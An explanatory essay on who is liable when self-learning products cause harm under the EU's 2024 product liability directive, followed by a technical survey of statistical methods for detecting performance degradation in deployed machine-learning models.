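When a product injures someone or damages property, a new EU law rules out most of the defence that the product learned its harmful behaviour from users after the sale. Philosophers have debated this kind of defence for more than twenty years. For example, if a collision happened because a navigation system had learned to send drivers down a dangerous road, the company that made the system could argue that nobody there chose the road and that the system learned it from users' journeys after the sale.

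### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides control between the maker and the user. It describes what the machine will do, so a user who switches it on accepts responsibility for those results, and the maker is responsible for anything else. If someone carelessly burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

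No manual can describe everything a machine will do if it learns in use. Matthias gives the example of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings to suit the building. It may be possible to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors as it learns. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. He also thinks that society can't realistically give up these machines, so it faces a growing "responsibility gap".

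The argument is strongest for models whose weights change in use. The maker of a frozen model can't test every input, but it can test the weights its customers will use.

### Control over the decision to release

Matthias notes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But the manufacturer has choices beyond whether to sell the lifts. For example, it could add a fixed rule that gives priority to anyone who has waited five minutes. It still couldn't predict each wait, but half-hour waits would become very unlikely. The manufacturer also decides how fast the lifts learn and whether anyone checks the results.

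Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that responsibility gaps don't exist. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still to blame for getting into the car drunk. In the same way, designers, manufacturers or regulators can be indirectly to blame for what a machine does. If they all took proper care, the harm was an accident and nobody deserves blame.

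They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. This argument is less persuasive, because it depends on a particular meaning of "fitting" and won't satisfy people who are troubled by serious harm for which nobody is to blame. Their practical proposal to look for "control gaps", where a machine has less control over its effects than it morally should, is more useful. They say the people who build and regulate machines have a duty to close these gaps. The lifts without a five-minute rule arguably have such a gap.

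Lauwaert and Oimann argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that developers who can't predict what a system will decide have a duty to think even more carefully than other designers about its possible effects. They also distinguish the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands, in which several people are to blame but it is hard to establish each one's share. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, nearly 200 people died. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design had several faults. Many harms from live data resemble the ferry disaster, because a data supplier, a developer and an operator may all have contributed.

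These replies are about blame. They imply that if everyone involved was careful, the injured person was unlucky, but someone still has to pay the hospital bill.

### Overlapping liabilities

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) describes a self-learning drone that avoids a passenger plane but crashes and injures someone on the ground. The drone did what it was supposed to do and its operator couldn't influence the manoeuvre, so the victim may be unable to hold either the manufacturer or the operator liable. But the injury differs from a lightning strike because people chose to switch the drone on and may have created a danger by doing so. Custers and colleagues would therefore base liability on fault, on the ability to prevent harm, and on who benefits from the technology.

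One view is that design, deployment and use overlap when a product learns, because its users help to shape it. Under a proposal based on this view, everyone involved would be liable unless they could prove that they had no control, and each would pay in proportion to their influence. Someone who could notice a danger but not fix it would be responsible only for reporting it.

The main difficulty with dividing liability among several companies is collecting the money. Suppose a court sets an injured driver's loss at 100,000 euros and assigns 60% to a navigation company, 30% to its data supplier and 10% to a software contractor. If the supplier is bankrupt, the driver receives only 70,000 euros. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that suing many parties could also be very expensive. EU product law instead makes liable companies jointly and severally liable, so the driver can demand the full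 100,000 euros from any of them. That company can then try to recover the others' shares. This may be hard on a company that played a small part, but it protects the driver if another company can't pay.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* avoids much of the argument about control because it doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was at fault. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

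The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the opening explanatory paragraphs, clarify that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It originally covered products from after 9 December, but the previous law, from 1985, covers only those from before 9 December, so a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. A navigation unit placed on the market in November 2026 stays under the 1985 law, even if it causes an accident in 2030.

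### A wrong traffic report

Suppose a company makes a navigation unit for car dashboards and buys a live feed of traffic and road closures from a supplier. One foggy night, the feed fails to list a bridge that collapsed the day before. The unit directs a driver onto the bridge, and the driver breaks a leg in the crash.

Under the directive, a digital service is a "related service" if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. Recital 17 gives the example of the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A related service counts as a component, so a data feed can be a defective component. A driver harmed by a defective feed can claim from the makers of both the navigation system and the feed.

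The supplier might object that the missing closure was only wrong information. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. But recital 17 extends liability to related services because they affect a product's safety as much as physical parts do. No court has applied the directive yet, so it is unclear where courts will draw the line between information and a related service. The claim against the unit's maker is stronger because the driver can argue that the whole unit was unsafe.

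The maker is liable for the feed only if the feed is within its control. Under Article 4, the feed is within the maker's control if the maker supplied it or agreed to let another company supply it. If the driver had connected a free feed from the internet, the maker would not have consented to it merely by making the connection technically possible.

A wrong traffic report isn't always a defect. People can't expect a feed to show a collapse within seconds, but they may be entitled to expect it to show one from the previous day. The maker can't escape liability just by warning that traffic data may be wrong, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker isn't liable for the failure of the driver's internet connection itself, but the navigation unit could be defective if it then keeps presenting three-day-old closures as current.

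### A danger the product learned

Now suppose the feed is correct, but the maker updates the unit's routing model every night using drivers' journeys. Local people drive fast along a narrow lane with a blind bend. The model learns that the lane is quick and starts sending strangers down it, and two of them collide.

Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider how a product is affected by any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias treated unpredictable learning as a reason not to hold the manufacturer responsible, but under the recital, the manufacturer's decision to build in such learning supports liability.

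Manufacturers have a traditional defence that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. For example, a company might avoid liability if a shop stored its products in a damp room and they rusted. The same defence would seem to cover the dangerous lane, because the unit was safe on the day of sale. But Article 11(2) removes it if the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

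- a related service, such as the traffic feed
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates needed for safety
- a substantial modification of the product.

A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Recital 50 also mentions machine-learning algorithms as a possible source of later defects for which manufacturers remain liable.

Control also affects how a court decides whether the product was defective. Under Article 7(2)(e), the court considers the moment when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, the moment when that control ended. If the manufacturer was still updating the unit when the collision happened, its control had not yet ended. The sensible reading is that a court can then judge the unit as it was on the day of the collision, although the directive doesn't say this explicitly.

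The development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) contains a form of Matthias's argument. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test uses the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company knew, and the relevant period includes the time when the product was under the company's control. Because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, it might not protect the navigation company. Nobody could have predicted that the model would pick this lane, but comparing the new routes with a map of road widths might have revealed the defect. The defence would be stronger for a fault that no known test could detect. Member states can exclude this defence, though new exclusions must be limited to specific categories of product.

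### An outsider's false traffic jam

Suppose someone repeated Simon Weckert's 99-smartphone trick on a mountain pass. The navigation unit might send cars along a forest track around the false jam, and one might slide off. Under Article 13(1), the maker's liability for a defective product isn't reduced because an outsider also contributed to the damage. The driver can therefore claim the full amount from the maker, even if nobody finds the prankster.

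The driver still has to show that the unit was defective. Recital 55 gives one example of a defect, a security vulnerability that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. But the phones would send only true readings, and a court might decide that people can't expect a navigation unit to detect such a trick. The driver could then argue that the unit shouldn't send ordinary cars along an unsuitable track, whether the jam is real or fake.

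Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. This could apply to a driver who went around a barrier, or who carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the accident. The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, but a maker may be liable for the resulting harm if it never supplied an update, such as a security update, that its product needed to be safe.

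### Evidence and presumptions

An injured driver usually can't inspect the model's weights, the feed or the nightly updates. If the driver presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. The manufacturer may also have to compile new documents, such as a list of the nights on which the model changed how it used the lane.

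Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the injured person but lets courts presume some facts. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. This includes a product that lacks logging required by law.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

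Once the driver has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect.

Article 10(4) is especially important for learning products. It requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, even after disclosure. Technical complexity can cause this difficulty, and recital 48 mentions machine learning. Claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works.

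Suppose the navigation company didn't store the exact traffic data behind the route, so experts test the model on 100 similar evenings instead. It chooses the lane on 70 of them with its current weights and on 28 with the weights it had before it learned the shortcut. So on at least 42 of the 70 evenings (60%), it would not have chosen the lane without the later learning. National courts often require a high degree of probability, so 60% might not be enough under the usual rules. It may be enough under Article 10(4), although the directive doesn't define "likely".

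The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, but it will usually need records to do so. If it has overwritten last month's weights, it can't disclose them or replay the decision to show that something else caused the accident. The missing records also help the driver show that proof is excessively difficult.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and Article 6 limits the kinds of damage they can claim for. The table shows how Article 6 applies to losses that a defective navigation unit might cause.

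| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A broken leg or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to the driver's private car, if the driver bought the unit separately | Yes |
| Damage to the car, if the carmaker built the unit into it | No |
| Damage to the unit itself | No |
| Damage to a van used only for work | No |
| Loss of private photos that the unit's software erased from a phone | Yes |
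| A contract lost because the driver missed a meeting | No |

The executive in Matthias's example would get no compensation under the directive, because a missed meeting causes purely economic loss. Under Recital 24, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not create liability by themselves.

A wrongly blocked card payment is also outside the directive, because a hotel guest whose card is refused has suffered none of the kinds of damage the directive covers. A bank that builds its own fraud scorer still counts as a manufacturer, since Article 4 includes companies that develop products for their own use. If a blocked payment prevented someone from buying urgent medicine and they became seriously ill, the illness would be covered, but they would still have to establish a defect and a causal link.

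People with other losses can rely on contract law, data protection law or national rules on fault, which the directive leaves in place. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a causal link. Custers and colleagues cited the proposal as a sign that the EU was moving towards their position. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A customer who sues a bank for carelessly blocking a payment therefore can't use the proposed presumptions.

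### The ten-year limit

Under Article 17, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, argues that this fixed limit doesn't suit products that keep learning. For example, a navigation unit that went on the market in March 2027 might learn to send drivers down a dangerous road in 2038. An injured driver would be too late to claim, even if the maker was still updating the unit. Izquierdo Grau proposes starting the ten years when the product leaves the manufacturer's control.

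This rule would protect the driver, but Article 17 expressly counts from the date the product went on the market. If the maker supplied updates until 2040, the rule would extend its liability to 2050, which might encourage companies to stop supporting old products sooner. Izquierdo Grau reports that the European Law Institute proposed a special rule that could lift the limit for damage caused by machine learning. Lawmakers didn't adopt it, so a court may hesitate to read a similar exception into the directive. He accepts that ten years may be long enough in practice because products quickly become obsolete.

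The directive already partly solves this problem, because the ten years start again after a substantial modification, a change large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. Izquierdo Grau notes that continuous learning might qualify, but he doesn't mention recital 40, which confirms that it can. The new period starts when the modification happens, so if learning substantially modified the unit in June 2034, the maker could be liable until June 2044.

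When a product learns gradually, there may be no clear date on which a substantial modification restarted the ten years. A unit that updates every night would change more than 2,600 times between March 2027 and June 2034. Each update might be minor, even if the last version is very different from the first. If product safety rules set no threshold for a substantial modification, a change qualifies under Article 4 only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A company that described the expected learning in detail before release could therefore argue that the ten years never restarted.

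### Whether only generative AI keeps learning

Izquierdo Grau also argues that the rule on continued learning should apply only to generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. He describes generative systems as those that keep learning from their environment and says that products with other kinds of AI can't change their characteristics after release.

Both claims are wrong as general rules. Most large language models are generative, but developers usually release them with frozen weights. A fraud scorer or routing model can update daily without generating text or images. Article 7(2)(c) covers "any ability" to learn and doesn't mention generative AI. Izquierdo Grau also lists the use of outdated data as a defect of continuous learning, but outdated data can cause errors in a frozen model just as easily.

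If a court followed his interpretation, it would not apply Article 7(2)(c) to the routing model that learned to use the dangerous lane. The injured drivers might still win, because courts must consider all the circumstances and Article 11(2) covers every kind of software. A frozen language model with a growing memory is a harder case, because a court could decide that it can "acquire new features" through what it stores.

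### National law and a US comparison

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state. Even where states act on time, some national rules will still differ, for example on how courts calculate compensation and whether they award it for pain and suffering.

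In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), a federal appeals court decided a case similar to that of the bad traffic feed. A cargo plane had hit a mountain in Alaska in 1973 while its crew was using an approach chart published by Jeppesen. The court treated the chart as a product and allowed Jeppesen to be held liable without fault, even though the error came from the US government landing procedure on which the chart was based. In 1991 the same court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers had been poisoned. It compared aeronautical charts to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use a compass.

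US law is less clear about dangerous behaviour that a product learns after its sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, a product's condition at the time of sale or distribution determines whether it was defective. The navigation company could therefore argue that its unit was safe when sold, a defence that Article 11(2) removes in the EU. The injured drivers could reply that each nightly update was a new distribution, but a US court might not agree.

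## Detecting harmful change in a deployed model

A company responsible for a deployed model needs to notice when the model gets worse. A bank, for example, can monitor the payments entering its fraud model and the model's scores, confidence and errors. The first three are visible immediately. Errors matter most, but finding them requires labels showing which payments were fraudulent, and these arrive late or never.

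### Tests for a shift in the inputs

A shift test compares recent inputs with a reference sample, which often comes from the training data. Suppose foreign terminals account for 3% of payments in the reference sample and 3.2% of payments this week. If each sample contains 1,000 payments, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 80% of the time, so the test raises no alert. If each contains a million, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, so the test raises an alert even though the change is just as small. A large bank that relied on such tests would get many alerts about differences that don't matter. If it tested 200 features a day at a 1% significance level, it would also get about two alerts a day when nothing had changed.

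Measures of distance depend much less on the size of the sample. Banks often use the population stability index:

**index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)**

The move from 3% to 3.2% gives an index of about 0.0001, while the holiday rise from 3% to 12% in August gives 0.13. The index measures how far the payments have shifted, but not whether the scorer handles the new ones well.

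A shift in the inputs can be harmless, because the extra payments may be of a kind that the model scores accurately. Harm can also occur without a shift, as in the phone-credit fraud described earlier. The model's scores and confidence don't reveal such harm, because a frozen model calculates them from the inputs, which haven't changed. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners have seen both harmless shifts and failures without a detectable shift in their own systems.

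### An alarm based on errors

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* introduced a method that follows the errors themselves, known as sequential risk monitoring. The operator first measures the model's error on labelled calibration cases from normal conditions. It then tracks the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. The operator can only estimate both quantities, so the method allows for bad luck in each. It calculates an upper bound U₀ on the original risk and a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, and raises an alarm when

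**Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance**

The tolerance is the rise in risk that the operator is willing to accept.

Suppose the scorer got 5% of 10,000 calibration payments wrong, and the bank would accept a rise of two percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper bound that fails with a probability of at most δ:

**U₀ = observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2 × number of cases))**

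If δ is 2.5%, the added margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 1.36 percentage points. U₀ is then about 6.4%, and the alarm line is about 8.4%. The lower bound is the error observed in use minus a similar margin. If this bound also fails with probability at most 2.5%, the total probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the true error rate has risen to 10%, it is 1.64 percentage points above the alarm line. The margin on the lower bound shrinks to 1.64 points only after about 6,800 labelled payments. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates. At each of these sample sizes, the chance of an alarm is roughly 50%.

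| True error in use | Labelled payments needed for a single check |
|---|---|
| 8% | No number is enough |
| 9% | 44,800 |
| 10% | 6,800 |
| 15% | 420 |
| 20% | 140 |

An error rate of 8% is more than the bank wanted to accept, but it is below the alarm line. With 100,000 calibration payments instead of 10,000, the line would fall to 7.4%, and the bank would need only about 2,800 labelled payments to detect an error rate of 10%. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, find that a related method also takes longer on average to detect smaller rises in risk.

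Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for the most variable errors possible. A common approximation based on how much errors vary at these rates would need only about 520 payments, but its false-alarm probability is approximate. The monitoring studies discussed below use bounds that estimate the variation from the data and still guarantee the stated probability.

### Bounds that hold at every check

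The figure of 6,800 applies only if the bank checks once, at a time chosen in advance. In practice it would want to check every day, and each extra check adds to the chance of a false alarm. If the bank tested a fresh batch of payments each week, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.975⁵², or about 73%. If it instead pooled all its data so far at each check, the checks would overlap and the chance would rise more slowly.

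A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each check, that all hold at once with a stated probability, so the operator can check as often as it likes and stop at any time. A simple way to build one is to divide the 2.5% among the checks, giving check k a share of 2.5% / (k × (k + 1)). The shares are 1.25%, 0.42%, 0.21% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2.5%.

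Suppose the bank receives 500 labels a day and the true error is 10%. A single Hoeffding check on a day fixed in advance would need two weeks of labels. With the simple sequence, weekly checks would raise the alarm after four weeks and 14,000 labels, and daily checks after six weeks and 21,000. Daily checks take longer here because dividing the 2.5% among more checks makes each one stricter. Better confidence sequences need fewer extra labels, but being able to check at any time always requires some.

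Using the running risk causes another delay. Suppose the scorer's error was 5% for the first 50,000 labelled payments and then jumped to 10%. The average since the start would take another 33,000 payments to pass 7%, and about 102,000 to pass the alarm line of 8.4%. The bank could restart the average every month, but each month would have less data and need its own share of the false-alarm probability.

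### Monitoring an adapting model without labels

Schirmer and colleagues extended this approach to test-time adaptation, in which the model keeps changing and no labels arrive. They compared the original model's risk under normal conditions with the average risk of the versions in use at each step. To work without labels, they built on *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), which monitored a frozen model with a separate estimator that predicted its errors.

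Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty instead, which they define as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. A model that is 70% sure has an uncertainty of 0.3. The monitor flags every case whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Some flagged answers are correct, so it subtracts the share of unnecessary flags on the original labelled data. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the bound is essentially

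**running error ≥ share of live cases flagged − share of original cases flagged but correct**

Suppose the monitor flagged 8% of the original cases, with errors making up 3 percentage points and correct answers the other 5. If it flags 20% of live cases, subtracting the 5 points for correct answers gives a lower bound of 15% on the live error rate. The monitor then builds a confidence sequence around this bound.

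This conclusion needs an assumption about live cases, on average over time:

**flagged but correct ≤ flagged but correct in the original data + wrong but not flagged**

The table shows three ways a live error rate might relate to the flags. In each, 5% of the original cases were flagged but correct.

| | Useful uncertainty | Unnecessary doubt | False confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 14% | 4% | 2% |
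| Flagged but correct | 6% | 16% | 0% |
| Wrong but not flagged | 4% | 1% | 28% |
| True error | 18% | 5% | 30% |
| Calculated lower bound | 15% | 15% | Below zero |
| Does the assumption hold? | Yes | No | Yes |

The assumption protects the operator against false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will detect a failure. If the model has low confidence in correct predictions, the assumption breaks, which could cause a false alarm. The assumption still holds when the model has high confidence in wrong predictions, but the monitor then misses an error rate of 30%.

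### Moving the threshold after each update

Adaptation can make a model overconfident, because methods such as Tent update it to make its predictions more certain. In the earlier example where every payment at a new shop was fraud, the scorer's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.23 after one update and to 0.05 after ten. A monitor that flags payments with uncertainty above 0.20 would flag the first two frauds and none of the others.

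Schirmer and colleagues therefore recalibrate the threshold after each update. They run the new version of the model on 1,000 stored cases with known labels and choose the threshold that best separates its wrong answers from its right ones, as measured by the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and unnecessary flags. If an update lowers all the uncertainties, the threshold falls too. The model must usually be less certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but its probabilities don't have to be accurate. The stored cases come from the original conditions, however, so a threshold that works well on them may work badly on new inputs.

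The researchers tested four adaptation methods, including Tent and CoTTA, on noisy ImageNet pictures and on school portraits and satellite images from later years than the training data. They allowed a five-point rise in error and set the total false-alarm probability at 20%. With severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It also detected the excessive error on the portraits. It correctly raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet pictures or on the satellite images, where the error rose but remained within the tolerance.

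In another test, the noise increased gradually. The label-free bound stayed close to a bound calculated with all the true labels, so the lack of labels delayed detection only slightly. Treating uncertainty as if it were the error worked much worse, missing the excessive risk in all but one case.

The monitor also detected a collapse when Schirmer and colleagues set Tent's learning rate so high that the model soon gave every picture the same label. It raised the alarm shortly afterwards. This is surprising because the monitor relies on the collapsed model's own uncertainty. Recalibration probably explains it. A collapsed model also gets nearly all the stored cases wrong, so the best threshold for those cases flags almost everything.

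However, the monitor failed under severe shifts when used with methods that adapt only a network's last layer. With these methods, uncertainty varied so little at the start that the monitor could not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Replacing uncertainty with each picture's distance from the nearest typical example of a category, measured in the network's internal representation, gave tighter bounds. An operator therefore has to choose a proxy for error that suits the adaptation method, and can check the assumption behind that choice only with labelled live data.

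### Adding a few true labels

Zhang and colleagues avoid this assumption by collecting a few true labels and using a second model to label the remaining cases. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, corrects for the second model's mistakes:

**estimated error = error on unlabelled cases according to the second model + correction**

**correction = true error on labelled cases − error on those cases according to the second model**

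Suppose a second model labels 15,000 payments, and the fraud scorer's error rate measured against those labels is 6%. The bank also has true labels for 1,000 randomly chosen payments. On these, the scorer's error rate is 9% against the true labels and 6.5% against the second model's labels. Adding the 2.5-point difference to the original 6% gives an estimated error rate of 8.5%.

This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, provided that the labelled payments are a random sample of current payments. Random audits would meet this condition, but reviewers' verdicts on flagged payments alone wouldn't. The method also adjusts the weight it gives to the second model's estimates of the errors, reducing it almost to zero if they bear little relation to the true errors.

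Zhang and colleagues tested their method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one test, a frozen image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its running error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at around step 760, while monitoring with the true labels alone raised one at about step 800. After step 600, the operator therefore needed about 160 labels to detect the problem rather than 200, a useful but modest gain.

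The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during this test. The comparison is a little unfair, because they designed their threshold calibration for adapting models and left better calibration for frozen ones to future work.

Another test used a language model that began receiving harder questions at step 200. Its running error passed the limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for monitoring with true labels alone. The first 80 steps of the delay came from averaging the new errors with the earlier good results, and the remaining 220 or so came from waiting for enough evidence. The alarm came earlier when the second model was better, at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and about step 509 when a much smaller model did.

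### Clinical models whose warnings change treatment

True outcomes can also make monitoring results misleading when a warning leads doctors to prevent the harm it predicted. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Jean Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with a simulated model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. A clinician sees the predicted risk and decides whether to book an early follow-up appointment.

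The study compares six monitoring procedures, which combine three criteria with two sources of data. The first criterion is how often high-risk and low-risk predictions are correct across all patients. The second applies the same measure to named groups of patients. The third and strictest is whether predicted risks are overconfident in any group, such as 90% for patients whose true risk is 70%. The data come either from clinicians' ordinary decisions or from randomly assigning patients to follow-up or no follow-up.

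| Criterion | Conditions with random assignment | Conditions with clinicians' own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, on average or in named groups | Every patient has some chance of either treatment | The same, plus records of everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and a preliminary study of clinicians' decisions |
| Overconfident predictions in any group | None | Records of everything that affects both treatment and outcome |

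To measure how often predictions are correct, the monitor has to estimate what would have happened if all patients had received the same treatment. It does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If only 5% of high-risk patients go without a follow-up appointment, each of them counts as twenty patients, so a few patients can strongly affect the result. The check for overconfidence avoids these weights by comparing each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received.

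Jean Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of change, which differed in size, which patients they affected, and whether they changed the risk with follow-up or the risk without it. A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment detected change fastest when the whole population changed, partly because its measurements had already worsened when the model came into use, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Among the procedures that accounted for treatment, checking for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change.

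Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients' risk with follow-up, the less common treatment, but slowed it when the change affected risk without follow-up. The study concludes that checking for overconfidence using clinicians' ordinary decisions is a reasonable choice for this model. This method is also the easiest to introduce, since it needs neither random assignment nor a preliminary study. However, an alarm might only mean that the original model was already overconfident in some small group, so the hospital may have to correct the model's probabilities first.

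### Cumulative sums during the pandemic

Jean Feng, Gossmann and colleagues had earlier developed a monitor that uses only untreated patients and adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes, described in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022). Suppose a model gives every patient a 30% risk of nausea. Each patient who becomes nauseous adds 0.7 to a total, and each who doesn't subtracts 0.3. If the predictions are right, the total has no trend. If the true risk rises to 40%, the total grows by 0.1 per patient on average and reaches about 10 after 100 patients.

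This is a cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM. After each patient, it finds the starting point that gives the largest total change and raises an alarm if that change exceeds a limit. Unlike with a running average, a long period of accurate predictions therefore doesn't hide a recent problem. The researchers set the limit by simulating how large the total change could become by chance if the model were still accurate.

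Researchers tested the monitoring method on past records of surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A frozen model, trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019, predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, with a false-alarm probability of 20%. The monitoring total began to rise in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea medicines, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm couldn't be used to tell which of these had made the predictions worse.

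The monitor raised no alarm for a version of the model that was retrained after every ten observations. Retraining used 40% of the incoming data and monitoring used 60%, because using the same outcomes for both can bias the monitor. But monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change, so the test can't show whether retraining would have prevented an alarm in the spring.

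In simulations, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations after a large change. After a small change, fewer than half the runs produced an alarm, and in many runs retraining had corrected the model before the monitor had enough evidence to raise one. A late alarm can therefore mean that a problem went unnoticed or that retraining was fixing it.

Heavy reliance on the model can also delay detection. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few high-risk patients for the monitor to check. Detection slowed substantially when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but not when it affected high- and low-risk patients equally. Jean Feng and colleagues mention withholding the model's recommendations for randomly chosen patients as a possible remedy, where this is ethical.

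### What operators monitor in practice

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They found that operators mainly monitor data, model behaviour, computing infrastructure and responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. Technical matters such as accuracy and shifts in inputs or predictions receive far more attention than responsible use. Because true labels are often missing, operators commonly use these shifts as a substitute for measuring performance.

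*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a later review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), covers 94 sources about systems in real use. Operating measures such as speed and cost are among the most frequently monitored, along with safety and shifts in inputs and predictions. Only two sources describe monitoring concept shift directly, though operators may still detect it because many also measure the model's accuracy.

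There is little evidence that these tools work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests outside live use, and only nine evaluate monitoring in a live system. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, and much of it comes from vendors' claims. Many of the sources are websites for monitoring tools, so the review is better evidence of what companies sell than of what operators use every day.

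Poorly set thresholds are a common complaint, and engineers may start to ignore alerts if they receive too many. In the Hoeffding example, reducing the lower bound's error probability from 2.5% to 0.1% would raise the number of labelled payments needed from 6,800 to about 12,800. The bank would get far fewer false alarms, but at 500 labels a day it would take about 12 days longer to detect a real problem. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that operators for whom delay is worse than a false alarm could accept a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms happen on average instead of the chance of ever having one.

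Detection and alerts are mostly automatic, but people still do much of the monitor setup and alert investigation. Finding which component caused a problem is the most frequently reported difficulty in the 2026 review, followed by unclear responsibilities and a lack of skills. None of the sources covers the whole system, from incoming data to the effects on users and the business. A bank might therefore detect that its scoring model has got worse and still not know whether to contact its data supplier or its own engineers.

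### Rare harms and small groups

An average can hide a serious problem that affects few cases. Suppose a medical assistant gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000, and an update raises this to five. The overall error rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points, well below a two-point tolerance.

The operator could count dangerous answers separately and raise an alarm if it finds at least four in 10,000. In a single check, this rule would have about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 74% chance of detecting the increase. But experts would have to examine all 10,000 answers, and by then the assistant would have given dangerous advice about five times.

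Harm to a small group of users is similarly hard to detect. Suppose 2% of a bank's payments come from one group of customers, and the scorer's error for that group rises from 5% to 40%. The overall error rises from 5% to only 5.7%, so the bank's general alarm does not go off.

The bank could set a separate alarm for the group. About 200 of its 10,000 calibration payments would come from these customers, which puts the group's alarm line at 16.6%. In a single check, about 34 labelled payments from the group would be enough to detect an error of 40%. At 500 labels a day, with 2% from this group, collecting them would take three or four days. But the separate alarm couldn't reliably detect a rise in error from 5% to 10%, because 10% is below the line.

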